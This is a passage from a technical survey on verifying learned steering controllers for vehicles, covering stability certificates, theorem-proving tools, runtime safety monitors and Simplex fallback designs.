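Vu and colleagues use the certificate in training a steering network for a physical vehicle. Their training objective is the sum of three terms. The first is the squared difference between the network's steering and the predictive controller's. The second is the exact-Q gap, the extra cost of the expert's best plan when that plan must start with the network's command. The third is a barrier that grows without limit as M's largest eigenvalue approaches zero from below. If an update produces weights without a certificate, a projection step searches for the nearest weights that have one. Only certified networks may drive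 during the DAgger rounds.

The exact-Q gap differs less from ordinary imitation than it may seem. Vu and colleagues point out that with a fixed vehicle model and no active limit, an error of a given size always produces the same gap. For a single steering command, the gap is the squared steering error times a constant. A sharp bend makes the same error produce a larger gap only if it brings the car up against a limit.

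The test vehicle was a small car driving at 0.15 m/s on an indoor track. The car used a camera to estimate the lane, and a separate system used printed markers to measure the car's true position. The network had two layers of 32 neurons and sent a command every 20 milliseconds. The researchers compared plain cloning, training on the exact-Q gap, and a hybrid of all three terms, each with and without DAgger.

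| Controller | Lateral error | Exact-Q gap | Certificate margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive controller (expert) | 0.0415 m | – | – |
| Plain cloning | 0.0565 m | 0.0216 | 0.0214 |
| Plain cloning with DAgger | 0.0466 m | 0.0097 | 0.0249 |
| Exact-Q | 0.0558 m | 0.0152 | 0.0278 |
| Exact-Q with DAgger | 0.0394 m | 0.0192 | 0.0307 |
| Hybrid | 0.0430 m | 0.0350 | 0.0316 |
| Hybrid with DAgger | 0.0388 m | 0.0165 | 0.0362 |

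DAgger reduced the root-mean-square lateral error in all three families. The best learned policy tracked slightly better than its expert, but the difference is under 3 mm, and Vu and colleagues give one figure per controller and don't report how much it varied between runs.

Plain cloning with DAgger matched the expert's steering most closely, with an average difference of 1.82°, compared with 3.21° without DAgger. But three other learned policies tracked the path better. The exact-Q gap did not identify the best tracker either. It was also smallest for plain cloning with DAgger, while the hybrid with the largest gap came close to the expert in tracking. This may be because the expert is not a perfect tracker. Its steering changed by a root mean square of 6.4° per step, compared with 2.0° for the best learned policy, so a network that copied the expert exactly would also have steered abruptly.

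### What the six certificates distinguish

All six learned policies passed the certificate test, including the one trained by plain cloning with no stability term. Passing therefore cannot explain why one policy strayed 0.0565 m from the path and another 0.0388 m. Vu and colleagues also report no network that failed, so the experiment does not show that the test can separate good controllers from bad ones.

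The six margins, each M's largest eigenvalue with the sign reversed, rise in nearly the same order as tracking improves. But their size depends on an arbitrary scale, since multiplying P and all the multipliers by ten makes the margin ten times larger without changing the network. The paper describes no fixed scale that would make the six values comparable.

A more basic problem is that Vu and colleagues use slopes 0 and 1 for every neuron, so the proof must also cover a network that never steers. In their vehicle model, a car that is 10 cm off its path, parallel to it and not steering stays 10 cm off, so V does not fall for any choice of P. This makes the top-left entry of the matrix exactly zero, and a symmetric matrix with a zero on its diagonal cannot have only negative eigenvalues. The paper nevertheless reports negative values for all six policies, which cannot come from the condition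 and vehicle model as printed. Narrower sectors or a different model might yield a valid certificate, but the paper describes neither. Yin and colleagues had already called a lower slope of zero too coarse for this kind of analysis.

The tracking results are still valid because they do not depend on the certificate. The claim that the six networks are provably stable is unsupported, at least until someone repeats the calculation.

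### Theorem proving for steering and braking

Researchers can also prove that a decision rule is safe and then check whether a network's outputs satisfy it. One program for such proofs is KeYmaera X, in which people guide the proof and the program checks each step, including steps about continuous motion.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the idea with a car that can set its velocity directly. The same reasoning works sideways. Suppose a car is p metres from the lane line and chooses a sideways velocity v, which is negative toward the line, at least every T seconds. The rule is

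p + T × v > 0

A car that is 0.2 m from the line and updates its steering every 0.1 seconds may therefore drift toward the line at any speed below 2 m/s. Some gap will remain at the next update, when the rule applies again, so the car never reaches the line, however long the trip lasts.

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) present VerSAILLE, a method for carrying such a proof over to a particular network. If the network computes v = g(p), it is enough to check that p + T × g(p) > 0 for every positive p. This check covers only one decision, but the result holds for a trip of any length.

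The strongest results of this kind concern braking. Teuber and colleagues studied adaptive cruise control, where a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Using their tool, they found that one network, with four layers of 64 neurons, produced an unsafe acceleration for about 3% of inputs. They retrained it twice with extra training in the unsafe regions. The tool then proved it safe for unlimited time except at very small distances, which an emergency brake could handle. Their steering example is an airship in turbulent wind.

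The 2025 highway study by Prebet and colleagues is also about acceleration and braking, since the car stays in a single lane. Their improved network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs behind a car that braked hard, but an attempt to prove it safe with a verification tool found 11,059 regions of unsafe decisions. Simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking car ahead and 4,852 with ordinary traffic. A few of these crashes came from the simulator's coarse time steps, but nearly all remained when the researchers used finer steps.

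The main KeYmaera X result on steering a ground vehicle is *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, by Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues. The vehicle has to reach a waypoint with a given heading, within a margin of error. They describe its state by the centres of the tightest left and right circles it could drive, which made the formulas short enough to handle. They then proved that the safe states form a control invariant set, meaning that safe steering keeps the vehicle in a safe state and that some safe steering is available in every safe state short of the waypoint.

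The proof took several person-months. It covers the rule but not the network, so a separate component has to check each of the network's outputs and replace any that break the rule.

### Whether the model matches the car

Kopylov and colleagues assume that the vehicle is a single point and that its steering responds instantly. Assuming instant steering can greatly understate the distance a car needs to turn back. In the earlier example, the car drifting toward its lane line needed 18 cm with instant steering but 45 cm when its acceleration built up gradually. A proof that assumes instant steering would show that car to be safe 30 cm from the line, although the real car would cross it.

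The researchers met this problem on their real off-road buggy. Their network had reached over 99% of feasible waypoints in a simple simulation, but the buggy's controls were less responsive and less accurate. They retrained the network in a calibrated simulation, and testers found that it kept closer to the planned path than the buggy's existing controller. But the safety check had worked only in the simple simulation, and the team could not use it on the buggy because it still relied on the simple model.

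A misleading label can also cause a mismatch. In the highway study's simulator, the standard "brake" action only lowered the car's target speed by 5, so a car at speed 10 with a target of 20 would speed up to 15 after "braking". In both the formal model and the written specification, braking meant slowing down, so the researchers had to change the network's actions before the proof applied.

A proof can apply to a real car without modelling it exactly, as long as it covers a range that includes that car. The highway proof lets braking force and reaction time vary within bounds. This makes its assumptions easier to meet but its rule more cautious, because the car has to leave room for the weakest brakes and slowest reaction within those bounds. Yin and colleagues say their method could include some uncertainty about the vehicle, but only certain kinds would keep the joint search for network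 and certificate manageable, and their published example includes none.

### Whether the proof covers the network that runs

Vu and colleagues' certificate covers a network with four inputs: the lateral error, the heading error and their rates of change. The network deployed on the small car had eight: the two errors, four values for the curvature of the path, the speed and the previous steering command. A proof about the deployed network would have to treat the previous command as part of the state, because the network uses it to compute the next one.

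Yin and colleagues' training method treats the network and the certificate as separate objects and gradually brings them into agreement. In the car example, the algorithm stopped while a small mismatch remained, so strictly speaking the certificate applies to a slightly different network. Checking the final weights separately would resolve this, and it is a much easier problem because the weights are fixed.

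VerSAILLE avoids such gaps because its tool checks the network's actual weights, but the networks are small, with at most 256 neurons in the cruise control study. NVIDIA's 2016 steering network already had about 250,000 parameters, and many of the tools that track a car's motion over time have trouble with its convolutional layers.

### Whether the property is the right one

Stability means that the car eventually returns to its path. Yin and colleagues' car example covers this only for a straight road, and Vu and colleagues' condition also omits the path's curvature. Under the bicycle model, a controller that steers 1° for each metre of lateral error, plus a correction for heading error, is stable on a straight road. On the bend of 200 m radius, the car needs a constant 0.8° of steering, which this controller supplies only when the car is 0.8 m too far out. A car 1.9 m wide in a 3.5 m lane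 would therefore touch the line all the way round the bend, even though the straight-road proof is correct.

State limits can similarly be too loose to ensure safe driving. In Yin and colleagues' car example, the limits are 2 m of lateral error and about 57° of heading error. A car would leave its lane long before reaching either limit, and the linear model used in the proof is inaccurate at such angles. Their method could handle tighter limits, but the published proof does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane.

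Kopylov and colleagues guarantee that the vehicle reaches a waypoint, but not that it follows a particular route there, so the planner has to set waypoints close together wherever the route matters. The planner also has to handle obstacle avoidance.

### The verified racing car

The best test of these premises on a physical vehicle is in *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), which used a one-tenth-scale racing car that drove through hallways at up to about 2.4 m/s. The car's neural network received distances from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures range with laser beams, and returned a steering angle. The researchers trained the network in simulation using reinforcement learning, which rewards good driving, rather than imitation.

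For each network, a tool called Verisig computed a set guaranteed to contain every position the modelled car could reach. The aim was to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take one corner. Verisig proved this for seven of the twelve networks that used 21 laser beams. For the other five, it ran out of time or crashed, which does not mean those networks were unsafe.

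The researchers then tested all twelve in a real hallway of the same dimensions. Each network drove ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the unmodified hallway. The counts below show how many runs finished without hitting a wall.

| Networks | Surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

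With the surfaces covered, the verified networks did no better than the others. In the unmodified hallway they did slightly better overall, but one of the seven was safe in none of its ten runs and another in only two. The training algorithm made a much bigger difference. The six networks trained with one algorithm were safe in 54 of 60 runs, compared with 22 of 60 for the six trained with the other.

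The proofs were correct, but they assumed that the sensor never showed open space where there was a wall. The sensor made this error when a laser beam bounced off a shiny surface. When the researchers removed five beams near the corner in simulation, the cars crashed in much the same way.

How hard a network is to verify may hint at how safely it will drive. The tool splits the starting strip into pieces, and it needs smaller pieces when a network reacts sharply to small changes in its input. The two verified networks that failed in the hallway needed pieces of 0.2 cm, while 0.5 cm was enough for the other five, which were safe in 45 of 50 runs. Seven networks are too few to show that piece size reliably predicts safety.

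### Why camera input is the hardest case

Geometry gives the distance each LiDAR beam should measure from any position in an empty hallway. Even so, Verisig could handle only about 40 of the sensor's 1,081 beams, and about 90% of its running time went to analyzing the car and the beams rather than the network.

No comparable formula predicts the image a camera will record. It depends on the car's position, but also on sunlight, rain, worn paint, shadows and every other vehicle in view. A proof requires a description of all the images that can occur at each position, and nobody can derive that description from first principles.

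The distance between two images' pixel values is a poor indicator of whether the car should steer the same way in both, so a proof that only allows every pixel to vary a little is not enough. A change in brightness alters every pixel a great deal but leaves the road where it was, while a lens flare can hide a lane marking by changing only a few pixels.

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, therefore train additional networks to generate the images and include these networks in the proof. One network produces a clean picture for each position, and others add blur or change the contrast. They verified a controller for Mountain Car, a toy problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The controller received the car's exact velocity and a grey picture of 20 by 30 pixels. A one-megapixel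 colour image has 5,000 times as many values as such a picture. For blur alone, the proof consisted of 2,057 pieces that took an average of 17 hours each, a total of about four years of computing spread over a large server.

A proof that relies on generated images covers the pictures that the generating network can produce, and only measurements can show whether real pictures are among them. Waite and colleagues met this limit when they returned to the racing car and trained a model of its LiDAR faults on all 115 recorded runs, keeping none for a separate test. On average, a controller steered almost the same way on the modelled scans as on the real ones, but in the worst cases the steering differed by its full range of 30°. With this model and a network that filters out the faults, they proved that the car takes the corner safely, but they had not yet tried the result on the real car.

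Most proofs about steering avoid the problem by leaving out the camera and the software that interprets its images. Vu and colleagues' car used separate vision software to estimate its position in the lane, and their certificate assumes those estimates are correct. If such software places the middle of the lane 30 cm too far left, even a stable controller will hold the car 30 cm left of the true middle.

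## Monitors that decide when the learned controller cannot be trusted

Most proofs about steering leave out perception errors, so engineers also add a monitor, a component that checks during driving whether the learned controller should be allowed to keep steering. The monitor applies a rule to an input, such as the camera image, the proposed steering command or a separate sensor's readings. Often the rule computes a score from this input, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

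Three measures describe how well a monitor works:

- **Missed hazards**: the share of hazards that the monitor fails to stop. One minus this share is the monitor's coverage.
- **False alarms**: the share of safe moments at which the monitor raises an alarm.
- **Warning time**: the time between the alarm and the moment the car would crash or leave its lane.

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) counts a hazard as covered only if the monitor prevents the crash, so an alarm that comes too late is a miss. Whether an alarm comes in time depends on who or what takes over. In the steering fault that carries a car out of its lane in one second, an alarm after half a second is too late for a driver who needs two seconds to respond, but it may be early enough for an automatic controller that can turn the wheels back at once.

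A low false-alarm rate per time step can still mean frequent false alarms. In the simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, the monitor raised a false alarm at 0.4% to 1% of safe time steps. With ten steps a second, a rate of 0.5% is one false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

Some monitors predict where a command would take the car, which requires a vehicle model and the positions of the lane and obstacles. Others measure how closely the situation resembles the training data, on the assumption that a network is less reliable in situations it has not seen. These can work from the camera image alone, but they don't check what the car is about to do.

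### Real-time reachability

A direct way to check consequences is to compute every state the car could reach in the next second or so. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, do this 20 times a second for a small car in a mapped environment:

1. Take the car's current position, heading and speed, and the network's proposed steering command.
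2. Divide the next second into ten steps of 0.1 seconds. For each step, use the bicycle model to compute a box (a range for each quantity) that is certain to contain every state the car can reach during that step.
3. Test the boxes for overlap with the obstacles and the track walls.
4. Halve the step size and repeat with 20 boxes, then 40, and so on, while time remains.

If the boxes touch nothing, the command is safe for the next second. If a box overlaps an obstacle, the algorithm abandons that pass and tries again with smaller steps, because the box may overlap an obstacle that the car's path would miss. The algorithm has a limit of 25 milliseconds. Each pass takes about twice as long as the one before, so the algorithm stops if it estimates that the next pass will not fit in the remaining time. On a one-tenth-scale car, it exceeded the limit in fewer than 2% of control periods.

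The size of the neural network does not matter here, because the monitor uses only the command.

The boxes cause false alarms because they contain places the car will never visit. Suppose a car, treated as a point, moves in a straight line to a position 1 m forward and 1 m sideways during one step. The smallest box around that path covers one square metre. A post 30 cm to the side of the path's midpoint lies inside the box, so the monitor finds an overlap although the car would miss the post. If the step is halved, two boxes of 50 cm by 50 cm cover the same path, and the post lies outside both. Each halving of the step also halves the total area of the boxes. But the monitor may run out of time before the boxes are small enough, and errors accumulate from one box to the next, so a longer horizon makes the problem worse.

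Musau and colleagues chose one second because their car could stop within that time from speeds of up to 1.5 m/s. A road car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds to stop.

Assuming that the steering stays fixed over the horizon causes more false alarms. A car that enters a bend of 200 m radius at 20 m/s with its wheels straight leaves its lane after 0.9 seconds. A monitor with a one-second horizon would therefore start raising an alarm 0.1 seconds before the bend, and one with a two-second horizon 1.1 seconds before, even if the network was about to steer correctly. Musau and colleagues would prefer to predict the network's later commands too, but for a camera-based network this requires predicting the images, the same difficulty that limits proofs.

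Assuming a fixed command can also make the monitor underestimate the risk. The check shows that the current command will not cause a collision within a second, but the network may output a worse command a moment later. By the time the monitor checks that command, the car may already be in an inevitable collision state. Musau and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and closing it requires a verified fallback controller and a matching switching rule.

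All of this starts from the car's current state, which sensors measure imperfectly. In *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) continuously compute an upper and lower bound for each quantity instead of a single estimate. To carry these bounds through a neural network, they separate its positive and negative weights. If a neuron computes 2x − 3y, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, its largest value is 4, from the largest x and smallest y, and its smallest is −1, from the smallest x and largest y. They demonstrated the method on a simulated lateral control system. The bounds are valid only if the vehicle model and the assumed limits on its inputs are correct, and without careful design they can become too wide to be useful.

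### Certified control

A consequence monitor still has to know where the obstacles are. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues argue that this puts three requirements in conflict. A monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent accidents in a wide range of ordinary conditions. Meeting the last two together requires sophisticated perception, which is too complex to verify. In falling snow, for example, a simple monitor that brakes for a few nearby LiDAR reflections will brake for snowflakes, while one that waits for many reflections may miss a motorcycle.

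One solution is to make the main controller submit a certificate with each action it proposes. The certificate contains selected sensor readings, which the sensor has signed cryptographically so that the controller cannot alter them. A small checker then tests whether these readings show that the action is safe. The checker can stay small even if finding the right readings takes a large and unreliable program.

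To show that the lane ahead is clear, the controller submits a certificate made up of LiDAR points that cover the lane's width and height. Each point is physical evidence of a clear line from the sensor to whatever reflected the beam. The checker only has to confirm that the points leave no large gaps, and it had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the program that selected the points. The researchers dropped confetti in front of a small car to imitate snow. The controller left points from the confetti out of its certificate, and the checker accepted the remaining points. When the controller wrongly discarded points from thin plastic cables representing fallen branches, the gap was too wide and the checker rejected the certificate.

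The permitted gap determines how wide an obstacle the checker can miss. With one setting, the checker can rule out obstacles wider than 3.5 cm at 3.7 m, but only those wider than 90 cm at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. At that distance it could miss a motorcycle, though not a car.

For steering, the certificate contains the camera image and the lane lines reported by the controller. The checker tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and whether they match bright marks or edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, the checker caught several wrong lane detections, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. It also rejected correct lines when one had faded or when queueing cars hid them. A check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 3.6 m.

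Painted lines are weaker evidence than LiDAR distances. A strip of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line, so Chow and colleagues added a check that the line lies on the ground. In a test with tape on a raised platform, the check rejected the false line, but it had to rely on the controller's own estimate of where the ground was.

The approach also requires the controller to output a justification for its action that can be checked, and an end-to-end network may not produce one. For example, openpilot's policy predicts lane lines only for display, so evidence that the lines are correct would not show that the steering is correct unless the checker also compared the steering with the lines.

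### Reconstruction error

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Stocco, Calzana and two colleagues built SelfOracle, the usual example of a familiarity monitor. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild it from that code. The team trained it only on images from normal driving, so it should rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images, averaged over several recent frames so that a single odd frame does not cause an alarm.

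To set the threshold, the team fitted a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with a long upper tail, to the errors from normal driving. In one case, the fitted curve has a mean of 0.038 and 1% of it lies above 0.065, so a threshold of 0.065 should produce false alarms on about 1% of normal images. The calculation uses no examples of failures, which is convenient because nobody has a complete collection of them, but this also means it can't estimate how many failures the monitor will catch.

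The team tested SelfOracle on three steering networks, including NVIDIA's from 2016, in 72 simulated drives with added darkness, rain, snow or fog. They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds and counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The best-known version gave these results:

| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions |
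|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% is high if failures are rare. An hour contains about 1,200 windows, so the monitor would raise two or three false alarms an hour. If a car met one real hazard every 100 hours, a hypothetical figure, there would be about 240 false alarms for each hazard.

The long warning times call for some caution. The simulated weather worsened gradually, so the images were already unusual well before the car failed, which the team notes may have helped. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van would give no such warning. The choice of autoencoder also mattered a great deal, as one of the five reconstruction networks they tried caught less than 4% of failures at either threshold.

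### Ensemble disagreement

Another sign that an image is unfamiliar is disagreement among several networks trained for the same task. Engineers train perhaps five copies from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. If the copies output steering angles between 0.7° and 0.9° on a bend that needs 0.8°, the spread is small and the monitor raises no alarm. The copies are more likely to differ on images unlike the training data, because training has barely constrained their outputs there.

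*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) found that ensembles detected most failures in simulation with no false alarms, even with few networks. But the monitor has to measure disagreement about the relevant quantity. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measures disagreement about speed and not steering, partly because the steering angle it derives from a planned path also depends on the planned speed. This measure could miss candidate plans that have the same speed but turn in different directions.

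### An unfamiliar safe scene and a familiar dangerous one

Suppose snow covers the verges for the first time, but the road is clear and the network steers correctly. The autoencoder reconstructs the white verges poorly and raises a false alarm. A reachability monitor predicts that the car will stay in its lane, so it raises no alarm. The table above shows the same effect. SelfOracle's false alarm rate rose from 4.6% to 11.9% in altered conditions, on stretches where the car was still driving without trouble.

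A network that has learned to repeat its previous steering angle may keep the wheels straight as the car approaches an ordinary bend in good weather. The autoencoder was trained on thousands of such bends, so it reconstructs the image well and gives no warning. An ensemble may also miss the error, because five networks trained on the same recordings can learn the same shortcut and output the same wrong angle. The view becomes unfamiliar once the car has drifted far enough, but by then little time is left to correct the steering. A reachability monitor would flag the error just before the bend, as long as it has the correct lane position.

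### Detection rates for current planners

Recent evidence is mixed on whether unfamiliar input is a useful warning sign. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested several monitors on VAD, a network that plans a path from camera images. They counted a plan as a failure if it averaged more than 2 m from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it would have caused a collision that the human avoided. VAD's plans failed at 31% of the 5,119 recorded moments.

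The monitors were compared by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. Scoring how unusual VAD's internal representation of the scene was gave AUROCs of only 0.50 and 0.53. A small network trained on examples of failure reached 0.84 using VAD's internal planning data, and 0.90 using only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path. Adding the internal data to those three inputs did not help. For a different network, which draws lane maps, unusual internal data did give some warning, with an AUROC of 0.73.

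A monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 still misses many failures. Based on the published failure rates, flagging the riskiest fifth of moments would catch about 57% of failures and raise false alarms on about 3% of moments without a failure.

The overall figure also overstates how well the monitors detect steering errors, because many of the failures it counts are differences in speed. For sideways errors above 1 m, the same kind of monitor scored 0.91 over all roads but only about 0.70 on strongly curved paths, where such errors were twice as common as on straight ones. The navigation command alone scored 0.80 for heading errors, because these occur mostly in turns. Within sharp turns, every monitor was close to chance. The monitors had largely learned to recognise turns, and a monitor that flags every turn is no use for lateral control.

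In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a second network to predict the steering-angle errors of a PilotNet network from a map of the image regions that had most influenced the steering. It caught 42% of errors above 5° when the steering wheel was turned by less than 30°, and 68% when it was turned by 60° to 90°. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the monitor was useful. The 58% of errors it missed in gentle steering are not minor, because with a typical steering ratio of 15 to 1, an error of 5° at the steering wheel takes a centred car at 20 m/s out of its lane in about 1.4 seconds.

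Other studies of current planners report similar detection rates. The best uncertainty score in *Centaur* (2025) identified 62.8% of planner failures. A learned monitor in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) could catch half of all collisions on recorded data, but 37% to 54% of its alarms were then false, depending on the planner. In the same paper, letting the monitor brake the car in simulated collision scenarios cut the collision rate of the planner UniAD from 63.9% to 23.7%. So a monitor that misses many hazards can still prevent many crashes when the planner is poor.

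### Conformal thresholds

A network's raw score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of failure. Conformal prediction compares each new score with scores from recorded examples to set a threshold with a known error rate. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) favours it for use in vehicles because it needs little computation and works with any model.

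Suppose engineers have risk scores for 99 past failures and set the threshold at the fifth lowest. If the next failure is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the failure only if its score is among the lowest five, which has a 5% chance of happening. This holds even if the scores are badly scaled.

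The method limits either false alarms or missed failures, depending on the kind of examples it uses. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of robots, uses successful runs, which limits the share of successful runs with a false alarm but not the share of failures missed. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses 50 simulated unsafe flights at a time, which limits the share of unsafe flights missed. In tests on 500 flights, the miss rate stayed below the guaranteed limit, although the monitor only had to give 0.25 seconds of warning.

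Neither limit is much use alone, because a monitor could avoid all false alarms by never raising an alarm and catch every failure by always raising one. Both limits also depend on new cases resembling the recorded ones. The 5% doesn't apply to kinds of failure absent from the recordings, and unfamiliar failures are a main reason for having a monitor.

### A failure detector for a taxiing aircraft

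*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) combines learning with an analysis of consequences. It studies an aircraft taxiing along a runway in a flight simulator, a task close to lane keeping. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a wing-mounted camera, and a simple formula turns these estimates into steering.

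They first computed the positions and headings from which this controller would take the aircraft off the runway within ten seconds. This took about 15 hours, compared with an estimated 70 days for simulating each case separately. They then labelled each simulated image by whether the aircraft was in one of these states, and trained a second network to recognise the images where it was. The detector therefore learned which images lead to failure under this controller, rather than which images are unusual.

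In clear morning light, the controller sometimes mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night that marking was not visible, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same place. Large errors in the position estimate were sometimes harmless, while some small ones grew until the aircraft left the runway. An ensemble of five networks produced similar but wrong estimates in some of the dangerous states, and its estimates varied in safe states near the middle of the runway.

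The team trained the detector on morning and night images from three runways and tested it on evening images from the same runways and two new ones. With a standard threshold, it caught 98.0% of dangerous images and classified 94.3% of all images correctly. A conformal threshold with a target of 99.5% raised detection to 99.2% and lowered accuracy to 89.8%. Detection fell short of the target because the test images came from a different time of day and partly from new runways. On one of the new runways, the detector caught 99.9% of dangerous images, but its accuracy was about 71%, so nearly all of its mistakes were false alarms. It also did poorly at predicting failures caused by yellow lines, which none of the training runways had.

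The detector caught 99% of dangerous images, but letting it slow the aircraft reduced the share of starting states that ended off the runway by only 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%. Each alarm lowered the speed by 0.01 m/s. At 25 images a second, stopping from 5 m/s would take 20 seconds of continuous alarms, and some aircraft started too close to the edge to stop in time. A detection rate measured on single images does not show whether alarms come early enough for the fallback to work.

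### How retraining the controller changes the monitor's value

A monitor's catch rate applies only to the hazards created by the controller it was tested with. If that controller creates a hazard every 1,000 km and the monitor catches 95% of them, the pair should have one accident every 20,000 km. A retrained controller creates different hazards, so multiplying its hazard rate by the monitor's old miss rate can give the wrong accident rate.

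In an invented example, a controller causes 100 hazards over some distance and the monitor catches 95, leaving 5 accidents. After more training, the controller causes only 10 hazards over the same distance, but they are the difficult ones and the monitor catches 6, leaving 4 accidents. The car is slightly safer even though coverage has fallen from 95% to 60%. Assuming that coverage stayed at 95% would give an estimate of 0.5 accidents, an eighth of the actual number. If the monitor had caught only 4 of the 10 hazards, there would have been 6 accidents, and the extra training would have made the car more dangerous.

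Terrosi and colleagues found both effects in a driving simulator. They saved a controller at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, with and without a monitor that braked for obstacles. The controller learned by reinforcement learning and not by imitation, but the argument does not depend on the training method. These are the results for the second and fifth versions in heavy vehicle traffic:

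| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version of the controller crashed 26% less often than the second when each drove without a monitor, but 18% more often when each had the same monitor attached. Predicting the fifth version's crash rate from the second version's coverage gives a figure 39% too low, averaged over all four levels of traffic.

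These were immature controllers that crashed every few kilometres at best, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to a finished car. The fifth version with its monitor was still safer than the first. The monitor also could not cause harm in this experiment, because it was allowed to brake only in the last two seconds before a known crash. On a real road, a false alarm can cause an accident, for example by making the car brake hard in front of another.

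The monitor used LiDAR and the controller did not, following the usual advice to give them separate sensors. This protects against a fault that blinds both at once, such as glare on a shared camera, but the controller can still learn to avoid the same hazards that the monitor handles well. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that using the monitor's alarms as training examples could make this problem worse, because the hazards the controller still handled badly would increasingly be those the monitor misses.

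Retraining the network invalidates a monitor's measured coverage, though not a fixed limit on the steering command. A company that retrains its driving policy every few weeks therefore has to test the policy and the monitor together each time, or assume a coverage low enough to allow for the change.

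## Fallback controllers and safety filters

The Simplex architecture is less sensitive to retraining than a monitor alone, because its safety argument relies on a separate fallback controller that stays the same when engineers retrain the network.

### What Simplex requires engineers to verify

In a Simplex design, the learned controller normally steers, a simpler fallback controller can take over, and a switch selects which one steers. Engineers have to verify the fallback and the switch, but not the learned controller.

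*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) bases its safety argument on the fallback's recoverable region, the largest set of safe states that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. A command is recoverable if the system will still be in this region at the next decision. If the switch rejects every unrecoverable command, the system stays safe whatever the learned controller outputs.

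The switch therefore has to act while the fallback can still keep the car in its lane. Suppose a car on a straight road drifts toward the lane line at 0.5 m/s, and the fallback can push it back at 3 m/s². The fallback needs 4 cm to stop the drift. But if the switch checks only every 0.1 seconds, the learned controller could steer outward at 3 m/s² for that long. The car would move 6.5 cm and reach a drift of 0.8 m/s, which takes another 10.7 cm to stop. To allow for any command from the learned controller, the switch must act while the car is still 17 cm from the line.

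A switch that simulates the actual command can wait longer before handing control to the fallback. If the network's command keeps the wheels straight, the car moves 5 cm before the next decision and then needs another 4 cm, so the network can stay in control until the gap is about 9 cm. This leaves the network in control more of the time, but the switch has to run a vehicle model at every step. If the model is uncertain, the switch has to compute a range of possible next states instead of a single one.

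The fallback also has to keep working when the network's computer fails. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), the network runs under an ordinary operating system with a lot of third-party code and unpredictable delays. The sensing, steering commands, monitor and fallback run in a separate, protected part of the same chip, so the fallback can take over whether the network's output is late or bad. The researchers tested the design on a pendulum and a small rover.

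### Why the fallback keeps control for a minimum time

In the original Simplex design, a controller that had produced an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. In a car, the fallback controller would then drive for the rest of the trip, so later designs return control to the original controller automatically.

Returning control to the network as soon as its command is recoverable again can cause chattering, or rapid switching back and forth. Suppose the network keeps steering left toward the lane line. The fallback steers right for one step, which puts the car just inside the recoverable region. The network then regains control and steers left again. With ten decisions a second, the steering could reverse at nearly every decision, and the car would stay at the edge of the region.

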